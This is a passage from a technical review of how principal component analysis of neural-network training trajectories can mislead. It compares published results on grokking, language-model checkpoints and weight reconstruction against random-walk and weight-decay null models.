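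Schultze and Grubmüller conclude that the large protein's simulation contains little information about the energy landscape that governs its motion, and that clusters in such projections do not necessarily correspond to stable states. They do not give a percentage for the noise. Their evidence concerns the time courses and the clusters, and they did not test whether the directions would recur in another run. Recurring directions would not be enough to support a Markov model, because its states and jump probabilities depend on the time courses. Finding the same states, with repeated jumps between them, in several independent runs would be much better evidence than clusters from one run.

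## Neural-network training compared with random walks

In 2018, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein made the first direct comparison between PCA of real training runs and PCA of a random walk. They used two models. The first was a linear classifier with about 31,000 weights, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. After 10,000 training steps, it classified 29% of new photographs correctly. The second was ResNet-50-v2, a deep network with about 25 million weights, which reached 71% accuracy on the larger ImageNet collection after 150,000 steps.

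They ran PCA on windows of 1,000 or 1,500 consecutive steps at the start, middle and end of training, and on more widely spaced snapshots of the whole run. ResNet's 25 million weights were too many to analyse directly, so they first multiplied each snapshot by a random matrix to reduce it to 30,000 numbers. Apart from an overall change of scale, this typically alters the squared distance between two snapshots by about 0.8%, so it hardly affects the time courses. They also left out batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the signals inside a network, because it could have confounded the analysis.

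### Where the match held

| Window | Linear model | ResNet-50-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Variance more concentrated in the leading components than in a random walk, but curves of similar shape | Variances close to a random walk's after PC1 |
| Middle | Variances much flatter after PC1, later components mostly noise | Variances close to a random walk's after PC1, clear Lissajous curves |
| End | Later components mostly noise | PC1 at its most dominant, curves less like a random walk's |

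The deep network, ResNet, resembled a random walk more closely than the linear model did, probably because the linear model had largely converged by the middle of its run. After that, the linear model moved around a minimum, where a restoring force evens out the variances of the principal components, while ResNet was still moving into new regions of weight space.

ResNet's PC1 was the main exception. In the published plots of the middle window, PC1's range is dozens of times as wide as PC2's, but in a pure random walk it is only twice as wide. PC1 must therefore have held well over 99% of the variance, compared with 61% in a random walk. Because each axis in the plots has its own scale, the only visible sign of this difference is a slight outward turn at the two ends of the parabola.

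Momentum cannot explain such a large share. ResNet's momentum of 0.9842 makes each push last about 63 steps, which would raise PC1's share to only about 68% in a window of 1,500 steps. A constant drift can easily explain it, since a drift about 23% as large as the typical random push is enough to give PC1 99% of the variance over 1,500 steps. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's poster gives the length of the middle window as 15,000 steps, in which case 7% would be enough. They likewise concluded that ResNet moves in a consistent direction over long stretches of training, and their poster describes training as a "biased random walk".

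One reviewer asked for a test on a small, fully connected network, and the published version added such a network, trained on handwritten digits from MNIST. According to the abstract, all three models resembled a random walk with drift. The same reviewer asked why the study covered only ResNet's sixth convolutional layer. The published methods describe all of ResNet's parameters, although the conclusion still refers to "a layer". The question still matters because a pattern in the full set of weights may come from a few large layers.

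### A walk with shrinking steps

Over a whole run, both models took larger steps early than late, which gave their plots long tails. These plots resemble those of the random walk with shrinking steps described earlier. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein matched that walk's steps to those of a linear regression with 10,000 weights, trained on artificial data that some set of weights could fit exactly.

The regression had a definite goal, and the random walk had none. A short calculation shows how they can still look alike. Let e be the difference between the current weights and the correct ones, and let x be a training example whose d coordinates are independent with variance one. With a learning rate of η, the training step is

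−η(e · x)x.

Averaged over all possible examples, the training step is −ηe, which points at the solution. A single step is typically about √d times as long as this average. With d = 10,000 weights, the part aimed at the solution is only about 1% of the step's length, and the rest points in a random direction.

The error shrinks fastest when η is about 1/d. Let e₀ be the error at the start and eₛ the error after s steps. The displacement so far is eₛ − e₀, and the next step is on average −eₛ/d. Their expected inner product is

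(eₛ · e₀ − |eₛ|²)/d.

Each step multiplies the expected value of eₛ · e₀ by 1 − 1/d and that of |eₛ|² by almost exactly the same factor. Both start at |e₀|², so they cancel throughout the run. On average, later steps are therefore unrelated to the displacement so far, as in a random walk. The expected snapshot matrix is the same as for a random walk with shrinking steps, and in many dimensions PCA gives nearly the same time courses and shares of variance for both.

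At this learning rate, PCA of a single run cannot distinguish a model that finds the exact solution from a random walk, but comparing two runs can. Two training runs from the same start, with different examples, first move in nearly perpendicular directions and then converge on the same solution, whereas two random walks from the same start remain nearly perpendicular. A single run also looks more directed at lower learning rates. At half the rate, the squared lengths of the steps add up to only a third of the squared distance from the start to the solution, and the rest comes from steps that reinforce each other.

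### Resembling a random walk and being one

The reviewer who asked about the layers also doubted the theory that motivated the comparison. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein cited work that treats training as a Langevin process, which combines a pull towards lower error with random noise. The reviewer said that this treatment was a matter of major debate, and objected that the supporting papers rely on a version of the central limit theorem that is very hard to justify for networks with so many parameters.

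This objection weakens the claim that training is a random walk, but it has little effect on the warning about PCA. Cosine-shaped components also arise from drift, smooth signals and the purposeful regression above, so the warning holds whether or not the Langevin description is right, and cosines in a training run are not evidence that the weights followed a random walk.

Training without random noise can also give a smooth leading component. In *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2026) trained a digit classifier with about 50,000 weights on all the data at every step, which removes the noise that comes from sampling examples. They reduced each run to a single coordinate with a method closely related to PCA. At a low learning rate, this coordinate changed smoothly and in one direction. It became irregular only at high rates,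 where learning failed.

In another case, two researchers mistook the random-walk pattern for a fault in their software. They were studying networks that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. They explored the weights around a trained network with a sampler, which adds random noise to training steps. Their overall measurements all suggested that the sampler was unbiased, but a plot of the first two principal components of its path showed a regular curve. They concluded that the sampler must be drifting in directions that did not affect the other measurements, and one of them warned colleagues about it.

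That researcher later ran PCA on a simulated random walk and saw a similar, slightly simpler curve. An unbiased sampler produces such curves in any direction where the error is too flat to pull it back during the run. The plot was therefore no reason to doubt the other measurements, but it could not prove that the sampler was unbiased.

### The dispute over variance and flatness

A finite window can also distort which directions the weights appear to vary in most. Feng and Tu (2020), in *How neural networks find generalizable solutions*, trained a small network on handwritten digits until its error was falling very slowly. They then ran PCA on the 2,500 weights between its two hidden layers over ten passes through the data, or about 12,000 steps.

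The weights drifted steadily along PC1 and diffused along the other components. When Feng and Tu moved the weights along PC1 to test its effect, the gap between the network's scores for right and wrong answers widened, so the drift was making the network more confident. This test is much better evidence that the direction is meaningful than PC1's share of the variance would be.

Their evidence that the rest of the motion is low-dimensional is weaker. After PC1, the next 35 directions held more than 90% of the remaining variance, but in a pure random walk 14 would be enough to hold that much.

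The best-known result of Feng and Tu's 2021 *PNAS* paper is that, among the components after PC1, the weights varied least in the flattest directions. The variance was roughly proportional to 1/flatness⁴, where the flatness of a direction is the width of the region in which the error stays below e (about 2.7) times its minimum. If the noise were equally strong in every direction, the weights would vary most in the flattest directions, because little would pull them back. Feng and Tu's explanation was that the noise is stronger in strongly curved directions, because each small batch of examples has its own error surface and these surfaces differ more in those directions.

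Kühn and Rosenow (2023) found in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent* that PCA had exaggerated this relation. They first simulated 12,000 steps in 2,500 dimensions with the same noise and the same restoring force in every direction. The variance was the same along all the original axes, as it should be, but differed widely along the principal directions. PCA had selected the directions in which the weights happened to move most during those steps, which inflated the variance measured along them.

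They then analysed the 450 weights in the first layer of a small image classifier, once using the principal directions of the trajectory and once using the eigenvectors of the Hessian. The Hessian is the matrix of the error's second derivatives, which describes the error's curvature. It can be calculated at a single point, so its eigenvectors do not depend on how the weights moved.

Flatness is roughly proportional to one over the square root of curvature, so variance proportional to 1/flatness⁴ is the same as variance proportional to curvature squared. This makes the results comparable:

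| Network and method | Power of curvature | Power of 1/flatness |
|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier, principal directions | about 2 | about 4 |
| Digit classifier, theoretical prediction | 1 | 2 |
| Image classifier, principal directions | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| Image classifier, Hessian directions | 1.02 | 2.0 |

With PCA, the power rose from 1.02 to 1.54, about halfway to Feng and Tu's measured value. Their theory predicted a power of 2 for 1/flatness, but they measured 4 and attributed the difference to simplifications in the theory. The Hessian analysis gives almost exactly the theoretical value, so the difference was probably at least partly due to how they measured it. However, the networks and data differ from Feng and Tu's, so this does not show how much of the original excess came from PCA.

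PCA also misrepresented how long fluctuations last. Their duration seemed to depend strongly on curvature when measured along the principal directions, but it was nearly constant along the Hessian directions, as Kühn and Rosenow had predicted.

The relation held up, but they explain it differently. In ordinary training, each pass uses every example once, so the random errors in the gradient roughly cancel over a pass. In strongly curved directions, the weights return to the minimum too quickly for this cancellation to matter. Stronger noise is balanced by a stronger restoring force, so the variance is the same in all of these directions. In flatter directions, the cancellation limits how far the weights wander, so the variance is proportional to the noise and therefore to the curvature.

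Only 35 of the 5,000 most strongly curved directions in the whole image classifier were curved enough for the variance to be constant. When the researchers instead drew every batch at random from all the examples, the variance stayed constant over a much wider range of curvatures, which supports their explanation. The variance still fell in the flattest directions, because even 20,000 steps were too few to capture the slowest fluctuations. Choosing directions independently of the trajectory therefore avoids one effect of a finite window but not all of them.

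Two other papers support some form of the relation. *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks* (2023) derives it for linear networks. *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Dropout Algorithm* (2023) studies dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and finds the relation in samples of gradients as well as in trajectories. The random-walk artifact cannot produce the gradient result, because a set of gradients is not a running sum of steps.

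### Language models

Recent studies of language models have mostly measured how far the weights move, without running PCA. Their results are still relevant because the distances between all pairs of snapshots determine the principal components.

Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, measured how far the weights of five Pythia models moved from an earlier checkpoint. The models have 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and their checkpoints are public. Between steps 120,000 and 130,000, near the end of training, the squared distance grew as the number of steps raised to a power between 0.83 and 1.1. This is close to the power of 1 for a random walk and far from the power of 2 for steady drift. PCA of the checkpoints from this stretch would probably show a dominant, cosine-shaped PC1 even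 if the weights were only moving at random.

At this stage, the models' behaviour changed much less than their weights. Kishino and colleagues applied the same distance measure to the probabilities that each checkpoint assigned to 10,000 texts, and the powers were only 0.15 to 0.33.

Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, found more confined motion in one layer of OpenCoder-1.5B, a model trained mainly on computer code. The optimiser moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, which gives an estimate of how far a free random walk would go. Early in training, the weights covered 51% to 67% of that distance over 1,000 steps and about 65% over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, as a random walk with somewhat smaller steps would. Late in training, they covered only 30% over the longer interval.

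The percentages depend on a rough estimate of the step size, but the decline does not, because the learning rate was constant. Successive steps increasingly cancelled each other, as they do under a restoring force. But some of the motion was directed, since the overall size of the layer's weight matrices grew by more than 80% during training. With both confinement and steady growth, PC1's share of the variance could be above or below a random walk's, and the reported distances are not enough to determine which.

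*Progressive Cramming* compared PCA results from language models with a random-walk null, but it tracked compressed text vectors during optimisation, so its mixed results may not apply to weights. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* analysed the weights of small networks learning arithmetic, and reports that the first principal component's share of the variance was 5 to 20 standard deviations above a random-walk null.

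## A large first component as evidence of a learned direction

A random-walk null matters here because a centred random walk already has 61% of its variance in PC1. In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, Xu studies grokking, in which a network suddenly succeeds on new examples long after it has memorised its training examples. In Xu's main experiments, memorisation took about 500 steps and generalisation took between 1,900 and 3,400. Ootani (2026) points out in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* that researchers usually report grokking from single training runs, but Xu used three random starts for each task.

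### The grokking experiment and its null

Each network is a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, with two layers and about 290,000 weights. It receives two numbers from 0 to 96 and has to compute one of six operations modulo 97, such as a + b or a² + b². Half of the possible pairs are training examples. The networks learned four of the operations but never generalised on the other two, a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab.

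Every 100 steps, Xu saved the attention matrices, which control how the network combines information from its two inputs. Each matrix has 128 × 128 = 16,384 entries, and Xu ran centred PCA separately on each matrix's trajectory. The first component's shares of 68% to 83% come from the networks that generalised. Training stopped soon after generalisation, so a typical trajectory has only 20 to 40 snapshots. The expected share for a random walk of 30 positions is still 61%.

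Xu concludes from the gap of 5 to 20 standard deviations that the concentration is not an artifact of smoothness, but does not say how the random walks were generated. The omission is serious because the number of standard deviations depends as much on the scatter of the simulated walks as on the network.

### How much random walks scatter

The variance along each leading component of a random walk is proportional to the squared length of one weighted sum of steps. If the steps have effective dimension d, these squared lengths vary from walk to walk by a fraction of about √(2/d). Let p₁, p₂, … be the expected shares, 61%, 15% and so on. To first order, the standard deviation of PC1's share is then

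p₁ √(2/d) √((1 − p₁)² + p₂² + p₃² + …) ≈ 0.37/√d.

| Effective dimension of the steps | Standard deviation of PC1's share | Score for a share of 68% | Score for a share of 83% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.3 points | 24 | 76 |
| 1,000 | 1.2 points | 6 | 19 |
| 100 | 3.7 points | 1.9 | 6 |
| 16 | 9 points | 0.8 | 2.4 |

The same share can therefore be overwhelming evidence against a random walk or no evidence, depending on the noise assumed in the null. A null with equal noise in all directions has the largest possible effective dimension and the least scatter, so it gives the highest scores. These scores are inflated if the real noise is concentrated in a few directions.

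The published scores of 5 to 20 are close to those in the second row, so the simulated walks may have had about 1,000 dimensions. Or they may have had all 16,384 dimensions but uneven step lengths, which can raise the expected share above 61%.

How concentrated the noise is remains uncertain. Feng and Tu, and Kühn and Rosenow, found stronger noise in the more strongly curved directions, but they did not use AdamW, the optimiser in the grokking experiment. AdamW divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size. In a companion paper on language models, Xu argues that this scaling makes the noise nearly equal in all directions. The scaling evens out the noise in individual weights, but it cannot remove correlations between them, and correlated noise also has a low effective dimension.

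Two other results are better evidence against a driftless walk. First, all the reported shares are above 61%. In a driftless walk with equal steps, PC1's share falls below its average about half the time, whatever the walk's effective dimension. If the range of 68% to 83% covers all 12 runs that generalised, the chance that 12 such walks would all land above the average is about 1 in 4,000. Second, PC1's share grew as Xu included more of the run in the analysis. In a driftless walk it would stay near 61%, while the effect of drift builds up with time.

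### Drift without learning

A small constant drift is enough to explain the excess. With 30 snapshots, a drift 12% to 31% as large as the typical random change between snapshots would give the first component 68% to 83% of the variance. Within a single training step, the drift would be only 1% to 3% as large as the random part.

AdamW's momentum is too short-lived to be the cause. It makes a push last about 10 steps, which raises PC1's share by only about half a percentage point in a run of 3,000 steps. If gradients kept pointing in similar directions for longer, so that each push lasted about 125 steps, the share would reach 68% without any constant drift.

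Weight decay is a more serious candidate. At every step, AdamW also shrinks all weights towards zero, in this experiment by 0.1% at the full learning rate. Over 2,900 steps, the average time to generalise on addition, this alone would reduce the starting weights to about 6% of their original size. It would move the network in a straight line from its random starting point towards zero, whatever the task. Xu also trained networks with a much lower learning rate and weaker decay. These needed about 570,000 steps to generalise on addition, by which point decay alone would also have reduced the starting weights to about 6%.

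Weight decay also limits how far random noise can carry the weights. At this strength, noise alone would have a PC1 share of less than 40%, so a null without weight decay is wrong in two ways that partly offset each other. Measuring the angle between PC1 and the starting weights would show how much of PC1 comes from weight decay shrinking those weights.

Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, because networks trained without it also had moderately high PC1 shares. But these networks are a problem for the claim that the direction is connected with grokking, because only one run in a matched set of 12 without decay generalised, after 41,700 steps.

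Another result in Xu's grokking paper supports the same conclusion. Xu took ten successive changes between checkpoints at a time and compared the two largest singular values, which measure how much movement lies along the two leading directions. Their ratio would be 1 if the changes were perpendicular and equal in length. It averaged 1.40 before generalisation in the runs with weight decay, and 2.83 in the runs without it. The movement of the networks that only memorised was therefore more concentrated along one direction than that of the networks that went on to learn the rule.

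### What the intervention tested

Xu also tried to show that the principal directions cause generalisation. After step 500, Xu kept the part of each gradient that lay along 16 principal directions, two for each attention matrix, and weakened the rest. Reducing the rest by three quarters delayed generalisation by 600 to 800 steps, and removing it entirely prevented generalisation in all 12 runs. Xu concluded that grokking requires access to specific learned directions.

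The experiment preserved movement along the principal directions and suppressed all other movement, so it shows that the other directions are necessary, which is nearly the opposite conclusion. Complete suppression also froze every weight outside the attention matrices, including those that represent the input numbers and produce the answer, so the model's failure to generalise is unsurprising. The paper notes that restricting training to 16 random directions also prevents generalisation.

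At intermediate strengths, random directions had almost no effect. The paper takes this as evidence that the principal directions are special, but random directions would have little effect whether or not that were true. In a space of 290,000 dimensions, 16 random directions contain less than 1% of the length of a typical gradient. Weakening everything else is therefore almost the same as shrinking the whole gradient, and AdamW's normalisation cancels such a change.

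### Counting dimensions instead

An earlier paper, *Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics* (Xu, 2026), relies on the number of components. Xu trained transformers to add up marked numbers in a sequence, without AdamW's normalisation. Three or four components accounted for 90% of the variance in each attention matrix, and Xu concluded that training collapses onto a surface of three or four dimensions.

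A driftless random walk needs six components to reach 90% of the variance. Three or four is fewer, but in a run with 100 snapshots, a drift of 8% to 12% of the noise would account for the difference. Xu also found that different random starts gave the same number of dimensions but different orientations, and took this as a sign that the surface is an intrinsic geometric object. Independent random walks have the same property, so the constant number of dimensions is not evidence that the surface is real. The change of orientation does not prove that it is spurious either, because networks can represent the same solution in many different ways.

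### Centred and uncentred shares

In the companion paper on language models, PC1's share without centring was 78% to 81%, about what a random walk without drift would give. Xu nevertheless treats the PC1 direction, called the backbone, as a steady drift, and argues that centring would remove the drift and distribute it across all components.

Subtracting the mean from a trajectory does not remove a steady drift. Suppose a network moves along a straight line and its distances from the start are 1, 2 and 3. Subtracting the mean gives −1, 0 and 1, which still lie along the same line, so PC1 still explains 100% of the variance. In a long run, centring removes three quarters of the total squared distance due to drift and two thirds of that due to random steps. Drift therefore becomes somewhat weaker relative to noise, but it remains concentrated in one direction.

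Centring completely removes a displacement that happened before the first snapshot and stayed constant afterwards, so a researcher who cares about it has a good reason not to centre.

Xu also rescaled every displacement from the start to length one before running PCA, so that the most distant checkpoints would not dominate. For a long random walk without drift, rescaled the same way, the components' shares of the variance are 4/j², where j runs through the positive zeros of the Bessel function J₀ (2.405, 5.520 and so on). This gives 69% for PC1 and 13% for PC2. The measured shares for the whole network were 71% to 72% and about 12%.

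### A null that follows the learning rate

The learning rate in this experiment rose for 1,500 steps and then fell gradually until step 10,000. AdamW's steps are roughly proportional to the learning rate, so the steps of a suitable null model should grow and shrink in the same way. The last column of the table gives approximate expected shares for such a walk without drift or weight decay.

| Part of training | Measured PC1 share | Walk with equal steps | Walk following the learning rate |
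|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 0 to 4,000, rescaled | 59–60% | 69% | 57% |
| Steps 4,000 to 10,000, rescaled | 81–82% | 69% | 83% |
| Whole run, rescaled | 71–72% | 69% | 72% |
| Whole run, not rescaled | 79% | 81% | 89% |

At step 4,000, Xu doubled the weight of a secondary task in which the model had to recall a value paired with a codeword. The first principal component explained a larger share of the variance afterwards, which Xu interprets as the optimiser locking into a tighter drift. However, the learning-rate schedule alone produces almost the same increase in a random walk with no drift and no tasks.

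In the last row, the training path's share was 10 points lower than the null's, so the path was not simply such a walk. The gap is perhaps because weight decay and other restoring forces kept the later checkpoints closer to the start. The null leaves these forces out, so the agreement in the other rows may be partly luck. That agreement is still enough to show that the rise from 60% to 81% is not good evidence of a change in what the network was learning.

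Xu's evidence that the optimiser creates the backbone has a similar weakness. Early in training, the change in the weights over 200 steps had a cosine of 0.15 to 0.32 with the backbone, 20 to 30 times what Xu expected by chance, while gradients from single batches barely aligned with it. But the backbone is a weighted sum of these 200-step changes. In a driftless walk made of 50 equal changes, the typical cosine between a change and PC1 is 0.14. If the changes scale with the learning rate, the typical cosine peaks at about 0.26, near the point in training where Xu measured the maximum of 0.32. A single step out of 10,000 would have a cosine of about 0.01, so no special mechanism is needed to explain the contrast with single batches either.

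From about step 5,100, the path does depart from a driftless walk. The changes pointed against their earlier direction along the backbone, so the network was partly retracing its path. In a driftless walk, the expected alignment with the uncentred PC1 weakens over time but does not reverse.

### The largest shares came from networks that learned least

Xu also trained the same model with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a simpler optimiser that does not adjust each weight's step to the size of its recent gradients. Between steps 600 and 2,000, PC1 held 61.5% of the variance with AdamW and 100.0% with SGD. But AdamW reached a final error of 1.59, while SGD reached 5.10 with momentum and 8.12 without it.

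Weight decay explains the perfectly straight SGD paths almost exactly. The analysis covered about 25.2 million weights. If they started with a standard deviation of 0.02, the usual choice for models of this type, their initial distance from zero was about 100. That distance, together with the published learning rates and decay settings, determines how far decay alone would move the weights between steps 600 and 2,000.

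| SGD run | Distance expected from weight decay alone | Distance measured |
|---|---|---|
| Without momentum | 40.4 | 40.2 |
| With momentum | 54.8 | 54.2 |

The networks trained with SGD were mainly losing their random starting weights. PC1 captured all the variance in their paths, but its direction had nothing to do with language. Xu notes that the SGD paths are nearly straight and concludes that AdamW creates a richer structure, but the comparison is largely between an AdamW network that is learning and an SGD network whose weights are shrinking.

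The same shrinkage affects the AdamW runs. In a run of 4,000 steps, weight decay alone would move the weights about 66 units, and the measured displacement was 123. Unless the gradients opposed it, this shrinkage would account for about 28% of the squared displacement.

Xu also varied β₂, which controls how long the size of past gradients affects AdamW's updates. With β₂ = 0, the model failed. Its weights moved about 1,300 times as far as usual, and it got almost none of the recall tests right. Its PC1 share was still 81.3%, compared with 82.5% at the normal setting. Rescaling the displacements changed these shares to 52.5% and 68.3%, respectively, so the claim that the backbone weakens with lower β₂ depends on rescaling.

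### A null with measured step lengths

*Progressive Cramming* describes its null in enough detail to assess it. The study keeps a language model's weights fixed and optimises a single input vector until the model reproduces a piece of text exactly. It then adds the next word or word fragment to the text and continues optimising from the same vector. The trajectory consists of these successive input vectors, not weights.

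The table gives the number of components needed for 99% of the variance in the real trajectories and in the null, which combines the real step lengths, in shuffled order, with random directions.

| Model size (parameters) | Average number of positions | Components, real trajectory | Components, null | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 38 | 13.1 | 14.7 | 0.89 |
| 360 million | 53 | 15.3 | 18.3 | 0.84 |
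| 1.7 billion | 335 | 33.2 | 40.6 | 0.82 |
| 8 billion | 1,438 | 82.8 | 51.3 | 1.6 |

A walk with equal steps would need about 60 components in both of the longer cases, but the null, which uses the real step lengths, needed only 41 and 51. A few large steps account for much of the variance, and the largest were about 20 times the median.

In this null, the steps still have no preferred directions. If the real steps do, a random walk with the same preferred directions would need fewer components than the null. Uneven noise could therefore explain the small deficits in the three smaller models without any consistent movement. The result for the largest model is more robust, because its trajectory needed more components than even this null. Its path is less concentrated than a random walk, which is evidence against low dimensionality.

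*Progressive Cramming* also checked whether a low-dimensional path implies a low-dimensional set of solutions, and found that the solutions were spread over many dimensions even though each path occupied only a few. Runs that started from the same vector with different learning rates found equally good solutions about 1.5 times as far from each other as from the start. The cosines between the runs' displacements from the start averaged only 0.04 to 0.24.

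For weights, a better null model could randomly flip the sign of each measured change between checkpoints. This would preserve the changes' lengths, their order and the axes along which they tend to lie, including the effects of the learning-rate schedule, but remove any consistent drift. Shuffling the changes without flipping them would preserve constant drift and remove the effects of their order. Both tests need only the saved checkpoints. Researchers can also calculate the part of each change that comes from AdamW's weight decay and subtract it before running PCA, since the shrinkage at every step follows from the training settings.

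## Rebuilding a trained network from a few principal directions

Even if PC1 explains clearly more of the variance than it would in a random walk, its share does not show how movement along it affected the network's performance. Some researchers therefore test principal directions by rebuilding the network. They start from the initial weights, add only the movement along the first few directions, and measure how well the resulting network performs.

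Xu (2026), in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, trained transformers on three tasks at once: addition, multiplication and x² + y², all modulo 97. The 15 conditions combined three model sizes, from 315,000 to 2.2 million weights, with five strengths of weight decay, and the networks learned all three tasks in every condition. Two to six principal directions were enough to restore 95% of the original accuracy on every task. Restoring 99% took 3 to 16 directions in most conditions, but more than 30 in two. Xu concludes that a few coordinated directions encode the learned algorithms.

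The rebuilt networks kept their input embeddings and output layers from the end of training. These make up about a sixth of the weights in the smallest model, so the result applies only to the layers in between.

### How much of the distance a random walk recovers

The final network is one of the snapshots from which PCA computes the directions, so the directions are bound to recover much of its position. A random walk shows how much to expect. Xu used uncentred PCA, which turns a long random walk into sine waves. With n steps of length one, the kth component, with eigenvalue λₖ, is

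pₖ(t) = √(2λₖ/n) · sin(π(2k − 1)t/(2n)).

At the last step, t = n, each of these sines is at a peak or a trough, so pₖ(n)² = 2λₖ/n. The squared distance from start to end is n, so the kth direction recovers a fraction 2λₖ/n² of it. Because the eigenvalues add up to about n²/2, this fraction equals the component's share of the variance, 8/(π²(2k − 1)²). The table lists sums of these fractions and includes a walk with enough drift to raise PC1's share of the variance to 90%.

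| Directions kept | Squared distance recovered, random walk | Squared distance recovered, walk with drift | Accuracy of Xu's rebuilt networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 92% | |
| 2 | 90% | 96% | |
| 3 | 93% | 97% | 57–99% |
| 5 | 96% | 98% | 94–99% |

Xu reports that PC1 explains 90% to 97% of the variance and that the first three components together explain more than 96%. A random walk with 100 snapshots and a drift 12% to 29% as large as the noise would give the same PC1 shares, and its first three components would explain 96% to 99%. The training paths were therefore about as low-dimensional as such a walk. Xu trained on all the examples at every step, which removes sampling noise, so the random walk is only a baseline for the shares that the geometry guarantees.

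The 4% that five directions miss in a pure random walk comes mostly from the end of the run. The rebuilt position includes most earlier steps at nearly full size, but steps from the last 5% of the walk at less than half their size. It is as far from the end of the walk as the walk itself was with 4% of the run left. A checkpoint at the same distance from the final network would therefore be a useful comparison for the rebuilt network. Xu stopped training once all three tasks had generalised, so such a checkpoint might perform well or badly.

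### Position and accuracy

Being close to the final weights does not guarantee accuracy. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), Xu found that very small errors in the weights can make similar networks fail. Scaling the whole weight change up or down by 5% produces a squared error of only 0.25% of the squared distance between the initial and final weights, yet accuracy fell to about 1%, which is chance level. Undoing the smaller half of the individual weight changes, which made up 0.7% of the squared distance, also reduced accuracy to chance.

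In the same study, Xu's rebuilt two-task networks needed 5 to 10 directions to pass 90% accuracy on both tasks. Those directions held 99.2% to 99.9% of the variance. The rebuilt networks worked only when very little variance was missing, but some worked with errors probably as large as the errors from scaling or pruning that made networks fail.

The random-walk baseline does not predict this difference, so the difference is a real finding. It shows that the networks tolerate errors along the omitted directions unusually well, possibly because the omitted movement is mostly recent and has little effect on the answers. The difference is much weaker evidence that the first few directions contain the algorithm, because a rebuilt network that keeps 99% of the change keeps nearly everything, whatever the directions mean.

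### Removing one direction

Xu also reports that removing the first, second or third direction destroyed performance on all three tasks, and concludes that these directions hold structure the tasks share.

In a pure random walk, the second direction accounts for 9% of the squared distance from start to end, and the third for 3%. With enough drift to match Xu's PC1 shares, the second would account for about 1% to 4% and the third for 0.4% to 1.3%. All of these exceed the 0.25% that ruined performance in the scaling test. Since all three tasks use the same middle layers, an error of this size could easily ruin performance on all of them, even if the direction had no special meaning. The damage from removing the second or third direction therefore does not show that it carries the algorithm. Xu would need to compare that damage with the damage from equally large errors in other directions.

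The claim about the third direction also cannot hold for every network. For the largest model at the two strongest weight-decay settings, the first two directions alone restored 95% of the original accuracy.

### Why truncating each matrix fails

Xu contrasts trajectory directions with a standard way of compressing matrices. Any matrix is a sum of patterns, each the product of one column and one row, and its rank is the fewest patterns needed. Xu reduced the change in every matrix to its 64 largest patterns, which is half the maximum rank in the two smaller models. The paper's introduction gives the resulting accuracy as about 1%, but its results range from 3% to 87%.

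This comparison does not control for the size of the error. In the smaller models, 64 patterns captured only about 90% of the squared change, and accuracy recovered with around 80 to 100 patterns, which captured close to 99%. Trajectory directions also had to capture about 99% of the variance before the two-task networks worked. Much of the difference between the methods may therefore come from the size of the error.

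Weight decay is another possible explanation. In the runs whose length Xu reports, it alone would have shrunk the random starting weights to less than 0.2% of their original size. The change in each matrix therefore includes the removal of an entire random matrix, and reproducing that takes every available pattern. On average, Xu needed 44% to 52% of the patterns to capture 90% of the squared change, and 77% to 80% to capture 99%. For random matrices with the same shapes, the averages would be about 56% and 82%.

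Truncating the change leaves part of the random starting matrix in place, and this leftover noise may destroy accuracy. It could also explain why, for the smallest model, accuracy with 64 patterns fell from 67% at the weakest decay to 3.5% at the strongest, although the captured share was almost the same. The random-walk baseline does not explain this drop. If stronger decay leaves smaller final weights, the same leftover noise does more harm. Truncating the final matrices instead of their changes would test this explanation.

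Xu's joint method has a similar weakness. It writes each matrix's change as one long row and finds patterns across all the rows. If the rows are nearly perpendicular, as random rows would be, keeping only half the patterns loses about as much as leaving out half the matrices.

Fine-tuning starts from a trained network, so there are no random starting weights to remove. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, kept only the largest pattern in each matrix's change after reinforcement learning and rescaled it to the size of the full change. On average, this recovered 99% of the fully trained models' reasoning performance. This figure overstates how much of the improvement was recovered, because it is the rebuilt model's accuracy divided by the trained model's, and both include what the model could do before reinforcement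 learning. The method did not work for supervised fine-tuning or distillation, which changed the weights far more.

### Counting parameters

Xu suggests that the starting weights plus three to five directions and their coefficients form a "dramatically compact representation" of a network, and says that trajectory PCA uses far fewer effective parameters than the other methods. That parameter count includes the coefficients but not the directions, and each direction has one entry for every weight it changes.

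| What to store for the smallest model's middle layers | Numbers needed |
|---|---|
| The full weight change | 262,144 |
| Each matrix's change with 64 patterns | 229,376 |
| Five trajectory directions and their coefficients | 1,310,725 |

Storing the five directions takes five times as much space as storing the weight change they approximate. If only the coefficients counted, any network could be compressed to a single number, because one coefficient along the direction from its initial to its final weights restores it exactly.

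### Directions from early training

A fairer test is to compute the directions without the late snapshots. In a random walk, later steps are unrelated to earlier ones, so directions from the first 15% of the walk can recover only about 15% of the squared distance to the end, however many a researcher keeps. The first direction alone recovers about 12%.

*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on language models trained in mathematics by reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The researchers computed the first principal direction of each weight array from the first 15% to 20% of a 500-step run, fitted a straight line to the movement along it, and extended the line. The table gives accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems.

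| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Full training | Extended along PC1 | Extended without PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 48.2% | 71.5% | 71.6% | 70.4% |
| 4 billion | 64.0% | 85.5% | 85.6% | 82.8% |
| 8 billion | 73.9% | 88.5% | 87.4% | 87.2% |

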